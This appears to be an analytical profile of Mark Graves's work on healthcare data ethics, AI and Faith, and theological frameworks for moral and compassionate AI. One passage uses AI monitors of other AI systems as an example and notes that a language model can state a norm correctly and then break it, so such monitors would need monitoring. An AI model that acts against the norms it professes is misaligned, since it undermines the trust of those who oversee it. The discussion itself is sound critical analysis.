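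The two aims conflict less often than the objection suggests. Deleting the incomplete records was bad for both the patients and the data, because the remaining sample no longer resembled the hospital's population. But the aims can conflict. Suppose one program is correct for 90 per cent of the 9,000 patients with a regular doctor and 70 per cent of the 1,000 without one, while another is correct for 87 and 85 per cent. The second is much better for the smaller group but makes 120 more mistakes in total. Moral attention would lead a data scientist to notice this choice, but would not determine which program she should use.

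### Capabilities, audits and work in industry

Graves and Ratti used the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum to decide which consequences matter. It judges people's welfare by what they are able to do and be. A bicycle gives very little mobility to someone who can't ride it, so counting bicycles is a poor way to measure mobility. Similarly, the hospital's program might be equally accurate for two patients and send both an appointment, but help only the one who has a way to get there.

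They had already applied this to healthcare in *Microethics for healthcare data science* (2021), and in 2025 they made it a basis for auditing. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, they argued that it clarifies what is ethically at stake in an AI tool and guides designers in acting on it, using medical AI as their example. *A capability approach to ethical development and internal auditing of AI technology* concerns audits within the organisation that builds the system. For the hospital's program, questions in this spirit might include:

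| Technical decision | What an auditor could ask |
|---|---|
| Delete incomplete records | Whose health will the program judge less well? |
| Predict the cost of care instead of illness | Will people who can't afford care look healthy? |
| Send appointments by text message | Who will be unable to act on them? |

These questions are better than "is it fair?" because a developer can investigate each one. However, the approach is incomplete when capabilities compete. Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities and Sen declined to fix a list, but neither offers a formula for weighing 120 extra mistakes against better care for a neglected group. An internal auditor also works for the company that wants to release the product.

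Audits like these need a record of how people built the system. In *Explainable machine learning practices* (2022), Graves and Ratti discussed the philosopher Alex London's argument that medical AI need not be interpretable at the level of the algorithm. They pointed to "another black box", the practices of the tool's makers. The hospital could test its program thoroughly and still might not learn from the code that someone had deleted 950 patients from the data.

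According to his University of San Francisco profile, Graves has fifteen years' experience developing software and data systems for healthcare and the pharmaceutical industry. It lists him as a clinical data scientist at Roam Analytics and as an NLP data scientist and director at Parexel AI Labs, part of a company that runs clinical trials for drug makers. The profile gives no dates, but it lists both jobs above Notre Dame, apparently in reverse chronological order, so they probably came after his time there. He told AI and Faith that conversations in its network helped him connect his philosophical work with his "more practical and business-focused work" on ethics in healthcare data science.

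He told ReligionWise that a development cycle in start-ups sometimes lasted three days, and that when an ethical question came up he could spare about half an hour for it. He said companies also tend to hand ethics to the legal department, which developers prefer to keep away from their technical work. In one collaborative project he borrowed the idea of best practices from the pharmaceutical industry, where regulation covers how a drug is made as well as the drug itself.

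A developer can work through a short list of questions in half an hour, but can't form a virtue in that time. A data scientist who already has moral attention might spot the problem with the missing blood tests in seconds, but she would have had to acquire the habit earlier, in training or on projects with more time. Employers who work in three-day cycles have little reason to provide either.

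## AI and Faith: his role and public positions on AI

AI and Faith brings together theologians, ethicists, engineers and business people who want religious values to influence how people build and use AI. In *Getting Up to Speed on AI&F’s Strong 2025* (2025), board chair David Brenner described 2025 as the network's eighth year. That year it added 25 experts and six partner organisations and hired its first full-time executive director.

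Graves told ReligionWise that he heard about AI and Faith when the network had 100 to 150 people. He was used to gathering 10 or 15 people for a working group, so he thought, "this is a place for me". He began as a volunteer, then worked part-time and ran grants. According to AI and Faith, he joined in February 2022.

By 2025 he was the paid, part-time research director and led 18 research fellows, who presented their work at monthly meetings and prepared grant proposals. Brenner also thanked him for acting as volunteer chief operating officer and listed him as a board director and corporate secretary. Most of the fellows' research is independent academic work. AI and Faith says its researchers help educate policymakers about religion without advocating particular policies, so Graves's views on regulation are his own.

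Graves described part of the job as mentoring religious people who work in technology and can't take two years off for a theology degree. One woman at a major company said her co-workers were scared to take even a week's holiday in case they never caught up. Theologians, meanwhile, have trouble keeping up with AI. At recent religion conferences, Graves had heard speakers say that AI would never do some particular thing, and then someone who worked on AI would reply that it already did.

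### His current posts

Profiles of Graves differ on what he does now. One is from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that works with AI and Faith.

| Profile | AI and Faith | University of San Francisco | Fuller |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of San Francisco | research fellow and director; "Research Director" under prior experience | adjunct professor | prior experience |
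| AI and Faith | research director, under the heading "Research Fellow" | visiting scholar | current |
| IST | research fellow and director | not mentioned | current |

Graves was certainly AI and Faith's research director in 2025, but it is unclear whether he still is. "Research fellow and director" may be a loose version of "research director", or it could mean that he has given up that post and is now a research fellow who sits on the board of directors. The university's list of prior experience supports the second reading, and AI and Faith's *Artificial General Intelligence Resources* (2026) calls him a research fellow. But in *Teaching AI to Care*, AI and Faith introduced him as research director for the same podcast episode.

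Graves is probably an adjunct professor at the university, which is the best authority on the title it gives him. He probably still holds the Fuller post. IST's profile lists it as current, and that profile appears to be newer than the university's because it credits him with ninety publications rather than over eighty. Conversing, a podcast that interviewed him, also gives the post as current.

### Religious Voices and Responsible AI

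On 30 October 2025, IST and AI and Faith launched Religious Voices and Responsible AI, a project to help pastors, imams and religious educators teach their communities about AI (IST, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, funded it. Brenner said the two organizations shared a grant of almost $500,000. They planned to start with non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle.

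Speaking for AI and Faith at the launch, Graves said that the project "opens a credible path for religious perspectives" to inform how people develop and use AI. Brenner named the project as an example of the research fellows' work, but neither partner has said how much of the material Graves wrote. In March 2026, the partners announced thirteen expert advisers in IST's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026) but listed fifteen.

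Each finished course has five units. The Muslim course has a participant handbook, a facilitator guide and slides. The Christian course has a study guide, a moderator guide and videos that discuss ethical questions through scripture. A group needs between five and ten hours for the Christian course and at least seven and a half for the Muslim one. In the last unit, participants decide how to apply what they have learned, and the organisers then encourage them to take part in policy discussions.

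AI and Faith and its partner IST say on the website of their project, *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, that eight local organisations piloted the courses. They name only seven, including Lake Avenue Church in Pasadena, Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland and Zaytuna College in Berkeley.

The only result they report is that feedback from the pilots helped to set the recommended session lengths. They don't seem to have published how many people took part, what participants learned, or whether any of them went on to comment on a policy. The last matters most, because the project aims to bring religious communities into decisions about AI. A short survey before the course and another six months later would give some idea of whether it works.

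### How an AI could become moral

In *Theological Foundations for Moral Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Graves made a case for moral AI, by which he means AI that could take part with people in moral judgement. Such AI would have to predict the moral consequences of its own actions. He argued that engineers could build a system for moral reasoning but wouldn't know what it had to learn. Theologians and philosophers could perhaps supply the examples, but they wouldn't know which ones the system needed until somebody had built it. He proposed a framework that both groups could work on.

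The first step is to treat AI as an interpreter. Graves took from Peirce, Royce and Gelpi the idea that experience consists of encountering something and interpreting it. A person can interpret a loaf of bread at each of five levels, which closely follow those in Graves's earlier work on the soul. A moral AI would have to interpret its surroundings at all five levels and then apply each level to itself.

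| Level | A loaf of bread | What the AI would track about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | a paperweight | its position and boundaries |
| Biological | food | its use of energy and hardware, and the effect on others |
| Psychological | something to reach for when hungry | how its actions affect others' goals |
| Social | something to share | its relationships with people and other systems |
| Moral | something to give to the hungry | how its conduct compares with norms such as human flourishing |

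Someone who can see the bread in the last way makes a moral decision even by keeping it. Graves thought the same would be true of an AI that could interpret its world morally. He didn't claim that it would be conscious or have motives. The psychologist Dan McAdams distinguishes the self as an actor, as an agent with motives, and as the author of a life story. Graves's proposal covers only the actor.

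The second step is to bring the AI into a community of interpretation, a concept from Royce that Graves had earlier used to explain norms shared across cultures. Graves told AI and Faith that an AI able to share in such a community's goals and interpretations would have a kind of spirituality. He imagined an AI member of an international criminal court, an AI voter on a regulatory body and an AI on a charity's board. These examples go well beyond interpretation because they give the AI a share of power. Judges could consider an AI's reading of the evidence without giving it a vote on the verdict, and Graves didn't explain why it should have one.

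The third step is practical wisdom, the ability to judge what is good to do in a particular situation, weighing near and distant aims. Suppose a care robot brings meals to a man with diabetes, and he asks for a second dessert. On Graves's account, the robot needs some general knowledge of what is good, including respect for the man's choices and concern for his health. It has to recognise that these conflict here, and that it is involved because it is carrying the dessert. It then has to connect them with nearer goods, such as his pleasure tonight and his blood sugar tomorrow, before acting and learning from the result. A fixed rule would work badly because the best answer for a man in his last week of life may be wrong for one diagnosed yesterday.

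Graves told AI and Faith that an AI with practical wisdom could monitor other AI systems far faster than a person could, and ask a human when it met a dilemma. He also said that people often know what is right and fail to do it, whereas a computer does what its programmers tell it. His claim about computers is true of programs with written instructions. But a language model learns its behaviour from training and can explain a norm correctly and then break it, so a monitor built from one would also need monitoring.

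Language models were also developed in a different order from the one in the 2022 paper. Graves started from an AI with roughly the intelligence of an animal and asked how it could enter the human social world through language. Developers instead trained models on huge amounts of text, and the models learned to discuss ethics without an animal-like stage. This makes his framework doubtful as a plan for building AI, but the example of the diabetic man's dessert is still a good test of what a language model lacks.

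### Compassion, chaplains and virtue

Graves later proposed compassion as an aim for practical wisdom. He and four other AI and Faith fellows wrote *Compassionate AI and the Alignment Problem* (Graves, Compson, Bhojani and colleagues, 2024), an editorial about the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI act according to human values. They objected that debates about AI ethics usually privilege reason. They argued for compassion as a core value because suffering is universal, and discussed it from Christian, Islamic, Buddhist and scientific perspectives. According to AI and Faith's summary of the same title, one of their concerns was whether systems would still hold human values after many generations of AI building AI.

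Graves and Compson (2024) applied the idea to healthcare in *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being*. They wanted developers to make relieving suffering an explicit aim instead of relying on a proxy. A program designed to keep hospital stays short, for example, may cause a frightened patient to be sent home too early. They thought compassionate AI would be most useful in dementia and palliative care, which demand a great deal of compassion from carers.

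An explicit aim can also go wrong. A program that minimises pain scores might recommend sedating a dying woman who would rather be in some pain and able to talk to her daughter. Graves and Compson argued that compassion can protect a patient's autonomy, but the program must then judge when relief matters more than her wishes. That judgement takes practical wisdom, which Graves connected with compassion in *AI Practical Wisdom and Compassion* (2026).

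Graves also wrote about spiritual care in *Modeling Morality and Spirituality in Artificial Chaplains* (2024). In *There's an App for That*, a chaplain writing for the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America described researchers' attempt to use such a system. The researchers were studying whether spiritual care helps emergency trauma nurses cope with moral injury, the distress of having acted against their conscience or seen others do so. The study's leaders thought that AI chaplain avatars could replace human chaplains. Several chaplains objected, and the project stopped indefinitely, so it produced no evidence about whether the avatars would have helped.

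In *Gracing of Sociotechnical Virtues* (Graves, 2025), he argued that AI can be virtuous within the society that builds and uses it, even if virtue needs grace, God's freely given help, to be complete. He treated virtue as something that could receive grace, and illustrated his argument with the Protestant John Wesley, the Catholic Karl Rahner and, for the Orthodox view, the early bishop Irenaeus.

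Other Christian writers disagree. Ximian Xu used Aquinas to argue that an artificial moral adviser is less virtuous than a human because it lacks both the subject and the ultimate end of virtue. Xu allowed it only "delegated virtues", which could still help people develop their own. *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence* goes further, arguing that a system without moral responsibility can have only "ersatz virtues". Harris Wiseman rejected the idea that generative AI is spiritual, since it has no body, relationships or spiritual hunger.

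The dispute depends on whether virtue must belong to an individual. A hospital ward can be careful as a whole if its nurses check the software and the software flags their mistakes. But when a patient is harmed, the people on the ward and the software's makers must answer for it, and the software can't. Xu's delegated virtue explains this better than Graves's position and keeps most of the practical benefit.

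### Existential risk and regulation

Graves told AI and Faith that he saw "a huge existential risk" in AI. Existential risk usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but he used the term more broadly to include threats to the economy, health, dignity and well-being. He gave no probability for any of them. He also worried that people might build advanced machines without improving their lives, or focus so much on the dangers that they miss the benefits.

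Graves told ReligionWise that regulation can speed up the adoption of technology. He said healthcare usually adopts technology late, and guessed that electronic medical records came about 50 years after airlines began using databases for reservations. He saw AI as an exception because the US Food and Drug Administration decided fairly early to treat it as a medical device, so companies knew what they had to do for approval. Driverless cars had no such clear route, because state governments were still deciding how to regulate them.

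Clear rules probably did help, but the comparison is uneven. Radiology departments already had large collections of digital images with diagnoses attached, which suit machine learning well. Graves also compared a robot that drives on a freeway with one that assists in surgery, where a surgeon is present throughout. A program that looks for tumours has one purpose that the FDA can test, while people use a chatbot for almost anything. His suggestion for language models avoids this last difficulty by regulating how companies build them, including where they get their data, whether they have permission to use it, who tests the models and what result would stop a release.

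He also made a comparison with the Human Genome Project, which set aside part of its federal budget for ethical, legal and social questions. He said technology companies tend to leave such questions until afterwards. The podcast's host, Chip Gruen, pointed out that the government had funded the genome work. This is the comparison's main weakness, because a government can easily attach conditions to its own grants but needs a law to impose them on a private company. Graves replied that AI companies resist anything that slows them down because their leaders fear falling fatally behind in the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

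### Religious chatbots and human uniqueness

Graves thought religious chatbots could do some good. People may be less embarrassed to ask a machine a simple question, and may then find it easier to approach a pastor or priest. But he called it "just unethical for an AI system to pretend to be a human" and objected to apps that present themselves as biblical characters. In 2024 Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" and removed its clerical title within two days after a public backlash (Zheng et al., 2026, *In God We Trust In AI We Ask*).

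He was also concerned that during long conversations people come to trust a machine that usually answers well, though language models are bad at flagging questions they can't answer and directing people to better help. As the questions become more personal, the conversation moves further from what the developers designed the model to do. Safety features that steer users away from talk of suicide can make this worse for spiritual care, because they may also block the conversation a human counsellor would want to have.

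Some AI users report replies that seem to carry a spiritual message. Graves compared these to the face of Jesus in a piece of toast, which somebody is bound to find if people make enough toast. If one conversation in a million produced a startling reply by chance, three million conversations would give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one. He still did not rule out that God could work through AI.

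Users can't easily tell whether an app's makers tested it carefully or built it in a few days. AI and Faith's Trust and Accountability Project is trying to develop standards for certifying religious apps, which would help users more than advice to be careful.

Graves connected AI with earlier discoveries that made humans seem less special, such as the similarity between human cells and those of animals and plants. Many people responded by basing human worth on reason or creativity, and AI now challenges both. Graves bases human worth on humanity's relationship with God, so that people deserve dignity "even if we're not unique or exceptional". Believers then don't have to find a new uniquely human ability each time AI improves. This doesn't reassure people who don't believe in God, although the editorial's emphasis on suffering suggests a basis they could share.

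He said in the same interview that AI might be "plateauing a little bit". Progress in 2026 proved this wrong. His argument about dignity doesn't depend on AI plateauing, and faster progress makes the argument more useful.

### Whose religion?

One objection to using religion to shape AI is that it will favour some traditions over others. Graves recognised this difficulty. "In religion, not everybody agrees," he told ReligionWise, and asked whether the makers of an app for evangelical Christians should include papal encyclicals in its training data. There isn't enough religious text to train a fluent model on that alone, so developers have to start with a general model and adjust it. He said nobody had yet worked out the best way to do this.

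In 2022 he had suggested, as a partial answer, that an AI could model a representative sample of the world's ethical systems, which would reduce the bias introduced by whichever culture built it. He admitted that the sample could still be biased. Somebody has to decide what counts as representative, and a model trained on digitised books will learn much more about traditions that wrote and published a great deal.

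Even a perfect sample wouldn't determine what an AI should do. Suppose a terminally ill patient asks for help to die. Many Christian and Muslim authorities forbid it, and many secular ethicists would allow it, often out of compassion. An AI can describe both positions fairly, but if it has to advise the doctor, it must choose one or refuse to choose, and refusing also affects the patient. Graves agreed with the ethicist Susan Anderson that there is enough consensus to guide the construction of moral AI. There is not enough consensus on assisted dying, though there may be on cruelty and fraud.

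Graves's own work draws unevenly on religious traditions. His 2022 framework relies heavily on Catholic thought, and all three perspectives in the 2025 paper on virtue are Christian. The editorial on compassion is broader, but its religious perspectives don't include Judaism or Hinduism.

But leaving religion out wouldn't make AI neutral. As AI and Faith notes in its summary of the editorial, companies' focus on efficiency and speed to market already excludes other values. The objection is strongest when developers build one set of religious values into a system that everyone uses. It is much weaker against Religious Voices and Responsible AI, which gives Christians and Muslims separate courses and encourages them to argue for their own views in public, where people of other faiths or no faith can respond.
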